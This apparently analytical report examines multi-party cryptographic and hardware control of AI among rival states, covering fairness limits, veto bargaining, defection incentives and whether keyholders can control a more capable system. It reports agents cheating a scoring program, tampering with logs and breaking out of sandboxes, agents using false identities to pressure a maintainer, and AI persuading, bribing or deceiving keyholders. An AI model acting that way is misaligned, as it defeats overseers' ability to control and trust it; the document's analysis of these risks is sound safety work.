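Suppose A and B must combine their parts of a decryption to read a locked model's answer. If A sends its part first, B can read the answer and never send its own part. They could swap their parts in small pieces, but whoever is due to send the last piece can still withhold it.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no redesign of the exchange removes the problem. He studied a very simple joint computation, a coin flip between two computers. Each computer has to produce a result even if the other quits, since otherwise a party could cancel any flip it didn't like. So at every point in the exchange, each computer has a default result to announce if it receives no more messages.

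Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so with a fair coin they match only half the time. By the end they should always match. Each message can change only the receiver's default, so at some point one side must know more about the result than the other. A cheater can exploit this:

1. It follows the protocol until it is ahead, then looks at its own default.
2. If it likes that result, it sends one more message so that the other side's default can catch up, then quits.
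3. If it doesn't like the result, it quits immediately and leaves the other side with an older default.

This tilts the odds but doesn't let the cheater choose the result. Cleve's proof implies that if the computers always agree after r rounds of messages, some such strategy shifts the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2). That is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.01 for 1,000. More rounds shrink the advantage but never remove it, and stronger encryption doesn't help because the cheater doesn't need to break it. According to *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021), researchers have since found a two-party protocol whose bias shrinks about as fast as Cleve's limit allows.

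The theorem also applies to larger groups when half the members might cheat together, because each half can be treated as a single party. If cheaters are always a minority, protocols exist that guarantee everyone a result. Two rivals can't rely on this guarantee, because one cheater is already half the group. Adding a neutral third party would create an honest majority, but only as long as neither rival won it over.

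Most MPC protocols therefore offer what De Viti, Anand and colleagues call "security-with-abort" in *SoK* (2025). A cheater can't read the others' secrets or falsify the result, but it can stop the computation every time it is attempted. The protocol in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) still allows a corrupted party to receive its output before the honest parties receive theirs. Some protocols can identify at least one cheater, which lets a large group expel it and continue, but two rivals can't do this because expelling one leaves only a single party.

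### Partial remedies

Cleve's theorem still allows some computations to be fair. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can fairly compute certain yes-or-no functions, including whether both said yes. Two rival governments could use this to vote secretly on a training run, and a government that voted no would not find out how the other voted.

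The protocol works because each party learns the result at a time that depends on its own vote. If B voted yes, it learns the result first. If B then goes silent, A's computer treats the silence as a yes and reaches the same result. If A goes silent after learning the result, either B already has it or B voted no and knows that the vote failed. But the number of rounds grows with the number of possible inputs. There are only two possible votes but an astronomical number of possible prompts, so this protocol can't deliver a model's answers.

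Another approach is gradual release, which aims to leave both sides with a similar amount of work to finish the job if either quits. For example, A and B might reveal a 128-bit key to each other one bit at a time. If B quits with 88 bits when A has 87, B has about 1.1 trillion keys left to try and A has 2.2 trillion. This is much less fair if B has ten times as much computing power, because B would finish in a twentieth of the time.

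Pass, Shi and Tramèr proved in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that two parties can compute any function fairly if each has a sealed processor with a trusted clock. If only one has such a processor, they can flip a coin fairly but can't compute every function fairly. The proof assumes that nobody can extract the processors' secrets, and the attacks of 2025 cast doubt on that assumption. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) instead adds a third party to the computation, so that a cheater gains nothing by quitting.

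Rivals without any of these could ask many small questions and take turns receiving the answer first. A rival that quit early would then have only one answer that the other lacked, which is tolerable unless that answer is a weapon design.

### Who can block a renewal?

Refusing to sign a licence is a different problem, because a partly signed licence is useless to everyone. Refusing does, however, give the keyholder leverage. Aarne and Petrie analyse this in the most detail, for flexHEG chips. They call the states that sign rule updates "approvers" and expect them to be major powers or blocs.

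In the basic design, every approver must sign a change to the rules, so any one of them can block it. If one approver is comfortable with the current limits on training, the others can't tighten them, however alarmed they become. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver therefore sets the level of risk for everyone, and that a larger group is likely to include someone more risk-tolerant.

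Voting would avoid this but would expose individual states to coalitions. If a new rule needs seven of ten votes, a state with three votes couldn't stop the holders of the other seven from slowing down the one type of chip it mainly uses. It would need four votes to block the rule. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking share at n − k, the total votes minus the votes needed to pass a rule, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on a blocking share, which would give each of them a veto anyway.

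Because the rules would also expire after about three months, an approver could threaten a shutdown even against people who were content with the old rules. The threat is most credible from the state with the least to lose. A government with few locked chips, or many unlocked ones, could withstand a shutdown that severely harmed its rival.

Without the expiry date, however, a state could delay installing stricter rules until its rivals had installed them. It would then be the only state still able to do what the new rules prohibit.

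Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a fraction of the approvers extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. This would also keep the chips running if an approver disappeared, for instance because its government collapsed or lost its key. But an extension only preserves the existing rules, so the others could not fix a bug or add a restriction unless the missing approver returned.

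It is hard to choose how many approvers must sign an extension. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, any two approvers can refuse together and make demands of the third. With only two approvers, the only options are to require one signature or both.

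Chips could attest to the version they are running, which would expose a secret extension unless the owner claimed to have lost those chips in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Finally, a chip whose rules had expired could fall back to a restrictive baseline instead of locking. It might still run small computations and models that the approvers had already declared safe, but not frontier research. A refusal would then stop new development without switching off a hospital's software, which would give the refuser less leverage. States might even accept majority voting, since a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips revert to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie think the fallback would be very difficult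 to build into early versions, and doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

Another option is a ratchet, which would only allow the rules to be loosened. Owners could ignore any update they disliked, so nobody could threaten them with worse rules. But owners could also ignore security patches, and the approvers couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger.

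### The veto as a substitute for sabotage

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the veto might be worth keeping. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, it seems reasonable to require every major power's consent before anyone develops it. They think the veto would work best if it covered only research chips, leaving chips that run finished models under the baseline rules. They don't expect states to use it often. Its main purpose would be to give a state that was falling behind some leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

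They compare this to a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power. The last steps would be missile strikes and wider hostilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superpowers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect.

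A mutual veto resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in that any sufficiently worried rival can stop a project. Aarne and Petrie describe the veto as a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, list joint off-switches, which they call "multilateral maiming", among the measures that could make it more stable.

A veto has some advantages over sabotage. It is reversible, since the chips start again when the refuser signs, whereas a corrupted training run may be worthless. It is also unlikely to look like the start of a war. But sabotage works even on chips that have no lock, and a state keeps that option even if it negotiates badly.

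Withholding a signature is much safer for a government than bombing a data centre, but that safety also makes it tempting to do in a dispute about tariffs. A government that bombed a data centre would risk retaliation, so it would presumably do so only over something grave. The rules could discourage vetoes over lesser matters by making a refusal stop the refuser's own chips too, though that would deter only a state that depended on them.

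### Escaping the lock in secret

The case that worries Aarne and Petrie most combines cheating with refusal:

1. A finds a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions from a large number of its own chips.
2. It says nothing and trains models that the rules prohibit.
3. When the others want to change the rules, A withholds its signature. Their chips stay restricted, and if the rules expire without an extension, they lock.

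The lock now restrains only B, so A can use it against B. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that missile defences threatened nuclear deterrence in a similar way, because a state that could block a counterattack had less reason to fear one. The superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972. It would be much harder to agree limits on secret knowledge of software flaws, because nobody could verify that a rival knew of none.

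A flaw in the firmware could free thousands of chips at once, while opening them one by one in a laboratory would be slow. Extending the rules by majority would stop A from locking B's chips, but B's chips would still be under the restrictions that A had escaped.

Each state could hold a sealed code to release its own chips if a rival escaped, but B could also use its code to defect first, so its consent to the rules would no longer bind it. Without a code, if A escaped, B would have to break its own lock, build new chips or return to sabotage while A pulled further ahead. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to important states.

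### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to estimate whether an agreement would hold. Two rivals each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means secretly breaking the rules. Once the other side notices, the agreement ends and they race. The value of continued cooperation is set at 1, and three other numbers matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with cooperating.
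- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. Cooperation is stable when defecting is worth less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Defecting is therefore worth 1.35 (0.9 × 1.5) times the defector's chance of winning, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1/1.35, or 74 percent. If the other side noticed at once and the odds stayed even, defecting would be worth only 0.675.

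They base the 10 percent risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the average future.

They also say that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). This is a mistake. A defector that is certain to win gets U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 only when P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2:

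| Value of winning | Defecting pays above these odds, if P(doom) is 10% | Defecting never pays above this P(doom) | Aarne and Petrie's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% | 10% |

The error is most serious when the prize is large. If winning is worth 4 and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, cooperation would count as safe under their rule, but a player certain to win would get an expected 2.8 by defecting. The 74 percent figure doesn't depend on the mistaken formula.

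### How far to trust the model

The table also shows that cooperation depends heavily on the value of winning. Between equal rivals, the first to defect should have at least an even chance of winning. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cooperation therefore fails once winning is worth more than about 2.2, however quickly the other side reacts. Aarne and Petrie say that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued resources in proportion to their quantity. In using 1.5, they assume that a state mostly wants to keep what it already has. I find that plausible for some governments, but most of the argument depends on it.

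Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes defecting look worse than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the threshold above which defecting is worthwhile in the main example would fall from 74 percent to 61 percent.

The calculation also assumes fixed payoffs, but the value of winning may grow as AI becomes more powerful, which brings back Fearon's problem. If that value rose from 1.5 to 2, the odds needed to justify defecting would fall from 74 percent to 56 percent. A state can also wait for the best moment to defect, such as the week after it finds a flaw in the lock, so the condition has to hold for both sides at all times.

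The condition also doesn't account for suspicion. Suppose that whoever defects first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Defecting first is then worth 0.945, compared with 1 for cooperating, so cooperation is stable as long as each side trusts the other. But a state that waits while the other defects gets only 0.405. If A thinks the chance that B is about to defect is more than roughly 9 percent, A does better by defecting first.

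The state leading the race may not want to join an agreement. Under Aarne and Petrie's main numbers, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. They suggest that a state with those odds might still accept. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the other side, so that side could offer the leader a larger share of the benefits. The leader would then need to believe that it would keep receiving that share.

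Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several of these limits. They also call it unrealistic that a high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a state that is certain to win, since a state with a huge lead could give up some of that lead to make its AI safer.

### Why verification alone may be more stable

Because a state could secretly escape its limits, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification may hold better than one based on binding rules. The chips would prove to other states that their owners were following the agreed limits, but the hardware would not enforce those limits. If B caught A cheating, B could abandon the limits the same day.

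This freedom makes it easier to start cheating but reduces the reward, because if B can respond at once, A's chance of winning stays close to 50 percent. Under binding rules, A first has to find a way out of the lock. A may be very unlikely to find one, but if A does, B remains bound and A's chance of winning could be far higher.

Verification is also risky because, if an agreement collapses, both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can immediately use them for everything that was prohibited. The race that follows could be especially reckless. In the model, this higher risk of catastrophe gives both sides more reason to cooperate, but they would still face it if the agreement failed.

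A state could also claim that some of its chips had gone missing and then use them in a secret data centre. A limited lock would help here, because if chips needed operating licences, the approvers could refuse to license the missing ones. A state that had honestly lost chips could agree to this to show good faith.

Aarne and Petrie would still prefer binding rules if briefly breaking the limits could produce a decisive advantage. With nearly continuous verification, a violator would have to gain that advantage in perhaps a matter of hours, which they did not consider plausible in April 2025.

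## Does joint control hold when the system is more capable than its keyholders?

Rivals who share a lock may also have to guard against the AI system behind it. Each keyholder has a rough idea of what the others could do to break an agreement, but a system more capable than all of them might find a flaw in the lock that none of them knew about, or persuade them to open it. Nobody has tested a joint lock against such a system, but experiments and incidents with the models of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which parts would fail first.

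### How an AI system differs from a warhead

An AI system in daily use lacks the properties that made permissive action links (PALs) work well on warheads:

| Property | Warhead | AI system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on its own lock | None | May find flaws, or help a keyholder find them |
| Effect on its keyholders | Cannot communicate with them | Produces answers and evidence that they read |
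| What a thief gains | One bomb | As many copies as the thief has chips to run |
| Decisions for keyholders | One per weapon | One a week, or one for every answer |
| Knowledge of what it will do | Good | Often poor, even after the event |
| Cost of leaving it locked | Almost none in peacetime | Grows as people come to rely on it |

The most important difference is probably that the system can influence its keyholders. Bellovin describes a safety device, separate from the PAL, that keeps a weapon from detonating until it receives a particular 24-bit signal. The signal isn't secret, but designers chose a pattern that an accident would almost never produce, so its arrival shows "human intent". A single wrong bit locks the device.

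This works because the bomb has no influence over what the person wants. A signature on an AI licence also shows that a keyholder consented, but it is much weaker evidence that signing was a good idea if the keyholder signed after reading the system's own account of why it should keep running.

### Which failures does a split key prevent?

Control could fail in at least five ways, and splitting the key helps with only some of them:

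| How control fails | Effect of splitting the key |
|---|---|
| Someone breaks the mathematics | Too few shares reveal nothing, however clever the attacker |
| The software or hardware has a flaw | Little, if the flaw lets the system run without the key |
| The keyholders misjudge a request | Helps if they make their mistakes independently |
| One keyholder strikes a private bargain | Helps if one signature isn't enough |
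| Nobody can afford to refuse | Little, if every keyholder depends on the system |

The mathematics of secret sharing is the strongest part of joint control, since it stays secure even against unlimited computing power. Digital signatures lack that guarantee, and a very capable system might find a faster way to solve the mathematical problems they rely on. Rivals could reduce this risk by making chips check two signatures based on different problems, so that a breakthrough on one problem wouldn't be enough to unlock the chips.

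Flaws in software and hardware are a more immediate worry. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for the inquiry they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

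In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) on a hacking test called ExploitGym. From 7 to 13 July they used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

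According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. Their apparent motive was to find out how the scoring program worked. The account adds that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

Keyholders would rely on isolated systems staying isolated and on records being accurate. Both assumptions failed here, although the agents weren't trying to defeat a joint lock. If 7 percent of all transcripts were false, a keyholder who read 20 at random before renewing a licence would have a 77 percent chance of reading at least one false transcript.

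### Three valid signatures on a false request

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows that joint control can fail even when nobody breaks the cryptography or steals a key. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from a Bybit wallet that required at least three authorised signers to approve each transaction. The signers were senior Bybit staff (S&P Global, 2025). The FBI attributes the theft to the North Korean government (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

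*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves had altered the website on which the signers reviewed requests. It showed the signers what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they were approving gave the thieves control of the wallet. The website worked normally for everyone else.

The website belonged to an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. DL News reports that forensic investigators had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, so the exchange could have guarded its keys perfectly and still lost the money. Having ten signers instead of three would not have helped if all ten had used the same website.

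The signers could also have checked the request on the separate hardware device that held their keys. An investigator found that they approved it without checking the full details there, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. But those details were hard to interpret. Rivas and colleagues point out that the two versions of the request looked only slightly different, and that Bybit had approved a similar-looking legitimate transaction the month before.

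Bybit also had an AI program that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it didn't stop the theft. The program probably wasn't designed to monitor the supplier's website.

### Ronin and the stolen keys

In March 2022, thieves robbed Ronin, a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity, without needing to deceive the rightful keyholders about any request. The network had nine validators, computers that approve withdrawals, and any five of them could release funds. The thieves took control of five and approved the withdrawals themselves. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the loss at $625 million.

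The 5-of-9 rule gave much less protection than it appeared to. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, and that the thieves reached all four after compromising one employee. The fifth validator they used belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation tied to the game. In November 2021, when the network was under heavy demand, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

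If nine separate organisations had each run a validator, and each had a 10 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of losing five or more validators would have been about 0.09 percent. In practice, a break-in at one company was enough, so on the same assumption the chance was 10 percent.

Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later. Fortune (2022) reports that the discovery came after a user was unable to withdraw money, and that the company planned to require approval from eight of nine validators in future. That rule would have stopped thieves who held five keys, but it would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because all of Bybit's signers approved the thieves' request.

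### How often would keyholders approve a harmful request?

Suppose a request is harmful and each keyholder has probability p of approving it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a 3-of-3 rule fails with probability p³. A 2-of-3 rule fails if two or three keyholders approve, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| Chance of fooling one keyholder | 3-of-3 fails | 2-of-3 fails |
|---|---|---|
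| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

When p is above one half, the majority rule does worse than a single keyholder by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, which helps when keyholders are usually right and harms when they are usually wrong. Keyholders facing a much more capable system could usually be wrong without knowing it. Requiring everyone to sign is always safer than relying on one keyholder as long as their mistakes are at least partly independent, but it is only slightly safer when p is close to 1.

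The calculation changes if every keyholder relies on the same report. If a false report would fool all of them, and the report has a 10 percent chance of being false, the lock fails 10 percent of the time whether there is one keyholder or a hundred.

A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared report misleads every keyholder, and that otherwise each keyholder has an independent 10 percent chance of making a mistake. A 3-of-3 rule then fails 5.1 percent of the time, and a 10-of-10 rule still fails 5.0 percent of the time. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the report, so improving it would reduce risk far more than adding keyholders.

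Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each harmful request has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 will. Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require each member of a 3-of-3 group to wrongly approve no more than about 2 percent of the requests.

A system could make so many attempts to deceive its keyholders only if failed ones had no consequences. If the keyholders recognised an attempt, they would presumably shut the system down. The danger is greatest when they refuse a harmful request but take it for an ordinary mistake. The number of attempts also depends on the form of joint control. A 90-day training run with weekly licences needs only 13 approvals, while keyholders who jointly decrypt every answer could give 1,000 in a day.

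### How persuasive are current models?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper first appeared in June and later added a follow-up from September. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

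In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did.

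Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

In a separate experiment with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

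The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they can write. In the first two experiments they averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A keyholder reading a long technical case for renewing a licence might have the same difficulty.

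These results shouldn't be applied directly to keyholders. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, while a government official holding a key would have expert advice and a strong reason to be suspicious. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure how well the models can persuade people, not whether they would try to without being told.

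Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later. This is reassuring for decisions that keyholders can reverse, but a keyholder needs to be persuaded for only a few minutes to help decrypt the weights.

### The maintainer who refused

Models sometimes try to deceive people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

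In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. It isn't clear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

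One person's refusal was enough to stop the code, which is encouraging for joint control because a unanimity rule gives every keyholder that power. But the false identities show how a system could undermine the arithmetic above. Keyholders who are reassured by several experts all recommending approval need to know that those experts exist and reached their conclusions separately.

### Bargaining with one keyholder

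A system could win over a keyholder without deception by offering something the keyholder wants. It might promise A's government a weapon design or intelligence about B in return for a signature. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write that advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets.

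A split key protects fairly well against a system that has already won A's support. Under a 2-of-2 rule, the system would also need B's signature, and B has good reason to ask why A is suddenly so eager. A stop key that any holder can use is also resistant, because the system would have to persuade every holder not to use it. The protection is weaker under a 2-of-3 rule, because the system could get the second signature from either of the other two holders.

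Adding keyholders makes it more likely that at least one accepts an offer from the system. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two keyholders and 41 percent with five. A single keyholder who accepts might be able to do a lot of damage without a second signature, especially if they run the data centre. The system could show that keyholder how to bypass the lock in return for being run without restrictions. A split key can't prevent this kind of hardware failure.

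Keyholders could guard against secret deals with the system by letting none of them talk to it in private. But rivals would probably want private use, since neither would like the other to read its questions about defence or trade. They would have to choose between that privacy and protection against secret deals.

### When nobody can afford to refuse

Keyholders could be unable to use their veto even if the lock works and they see through every deception. Suppose refusing to renew a licence would cause a loss of C, a disaster would cause a loss of D, and the keyholders think renewal would lead to the disaster with probability s. Comparing these losses alone, they should refuse when s × D is greater than C.

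If a disaster would do 100 units of harm and a halt would do 1, the keyholders are justified in refusing when they think a disaster is more than 1 percent likely. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on the system so heavily that a halt would do 40 units of harm, the keyholders need to be more than 40 percent sure of disaster. They may never be that sure, particularly if the system is good at explaining away the evidence.

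Splitting the key helps only if at least one keyholder is much less dependent than the others. That keyholder could afford to refuse earlier.

Dependence can grow without anyone deciding to accept it. The permission that led to the Ronin breach began as temporary help with heavy demand. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Keyholders who renewed a licence every week for years could easily make the same mistake.

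The keyholders could limit the disruption caused by refusing by maintaining older systems as substitutes and holding regular shutdowns to check that the substitutes work. Both are expensive, and a government under economic pressure would be tempted to skip them. But the threat of a shutdown is weak if the keyholders have never practised one, even if it would work on every chip.

### The case for proofs

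Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, make the strongest argument that people could control a more intelligent system. They point out that however capable an AI becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". Like Christiano, they rely on proofs being much easier to check than to find:

1. People write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do.
2. An AI writes the program, along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification.
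3. A simple checker, which people wrote and can understand, verifies the proof.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, because a false proof will fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an existing checker of only 300 lines. A checker this short could suit rivals well, since experts from both sides could read every line and agree on its hash.

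The plan needs a lot of new technology. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are far too messy to verify directly, so they expect AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Nobody is publicly known to have done this for a frontier model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to guaranteed safety. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. Taken literally, this would rule out any lock with a code, because a lucky guess could open it. But the chance of guessing a 128-bit code is negligible, and rivals could reasonably accept a proof that failure is that unlikely. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities as a problem for future research.

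A harder objection is that a proof covers only a mathematical description of the machine. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real-world AI safe, partly because the next revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. More ordinary gaps in the description already cause problems. The devices that defeated sealed server processors in 2025 sat between the processor and its memory, so a proof about the software alone would not have covered them.

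Proofs therefore look most useful for small parts of the lock, such as the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have proved properties of a complete small operating system, seL4, but it took enormous effort. Nobody knows how to write a precise specification for "do no harm". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier goals, such as preventing access without valid credentials.

Their own remedy for manipulation is to give people less discretion. Secure hardware would check exact conditions before allowing each dangerous act, and people would vote only on changes to those conditions. Joint control could also work this way, with keyholders approving rule changes instead of separate requests. If each approval had a 0.1 percent chance of failure, approving ten rule changes instead of 1,000 requests would cut the chance of at least one failure from 63 percent to 1 percent. But keyholders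 would have to choose rules in advance for situations they might not foresee, and one bad rule could permit thousands of harmful acts.

### The case against containment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could check what came out of Christiano's encrypted box, has long argued that a system isn't contained if people read its outputs. A useful answer changes what somebody does, so the system can act on the world through its readers even if it never connects to a network and every proof about its hardware is correct.

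Greater intelligence makes this much worse in his view, because keyholders can guard only against the kinds of manipulation they can imagine. They might not feel manipulated. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who had said they would not release one, and both agreed to let him out. He never published the conversations, so it is hard to know how much they prove.

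Splitting the key doesn't answer this argument if the same message would persuade most people. The persuasion experiments give some evidence that it would, since the AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 participant groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

The experiments don't show that some message would persuade every careful reader, which the most extreme form of the argument depends on. The models moved opinions by about 14 points on average, which is well short of control, and the software maintainer did not give in to pressure. But a system wouldn't need to persuade keyholders to release it. They could release it by mistake, just as the Bybit signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer.

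Tegmark and Omohundro already accept that people can be manipulated, so the two positions differ mainly on whether engineers can make dangerous acts impossible before anyone reads the AI's answer. This seems achievable for some acts, such as running on an unlicensed chip. It is much harder for acts that depend on the answer's meaning, such as building a machine whose danger only the AI understands.

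### Do the proposed safeguards help?

Licences that lapse by default protect against a system that blocks a stop order. Tegmark and Omohundro describe chips that need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep running, an idea they first heard from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. They compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to depend on a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory.

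A lapsing licence stops the system in time only if the keyholders notice a reason to withhold the next one and the harm takes longer than the licence lasts. The agents at OpenAI worked on their cheats from 7 to 13 July, so a seven-day licence issued at the start would have covered the whole period. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert, but by then their unsanctioned activity had gone on for about three days. Monitoring would have to improve along with the licences, and neither would help once a copy of the model was running on unlocked chips.

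Narrow outputs reduce the room for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar restriction by limiting an AI to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater, which cut its replies to about 55 words. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters but was still about as persuasive as they were, so rivals who adopted this limit would still face the equivalent of an expert debater.

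A stricter limit would let the system answer only yes or no. A thousand such answers could carry at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, which leaves the system very little room to make an argument. But a single false "yes" could still be disastrous if the question was whether a new reactor design was safe.

A signature should also authorise only a narrow set of acts. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit might have avoided the theft with a simpler wallet, one that could only make transfers and described each request in readable terms. By analogy, a licence for a training run should never be able to change the list of keyholders or replace the lock's software.

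Separate reviewers would help most against the kind of deception Bybit suffered. In the earlier example, a shared report with a 5 percent chance of being false made a 3-of-3 rule fail 5.1 percent of the time. If each keyholder had its own report, with the same error rate but independent errors, the rule would fail about 0.3 percent of the time.

Rival keyholders have an advantage over Bybit here, because each would already want to use its own equipment and engineers. Some checks also don't depend on anyone's explanation. In the AISI incident, for example, a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment instead of relying on what the agent said.

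The benefit shrinks when the reviewers can't understand the work without help. If the system has designed a new training method that no human expert can follow, teams in three countries may all rely on the system's explanation, and their reports would then not be truly independent. The keyholders could ask other AI systems for advice, but they would then have to find out whether those systems shared the same errors or were working together.

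## Could AI systems hold the keys or advise those who do?

Governments could ask AI systems for advice, give an AI its own key share, or jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement. People can overrule a bad adviser fairly easily. An AI that holds a key would be harder to overrule, and an AI that enforces a treaty might have to resist being overruled to be useful.

### An AI adviser for each keyholder

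Suppose A and B each have an AI adviser, and the locked system asks permission to train its successor. The advisers could read all the code in the time it takes people to read a summary, and might spot flaws that people would miss.

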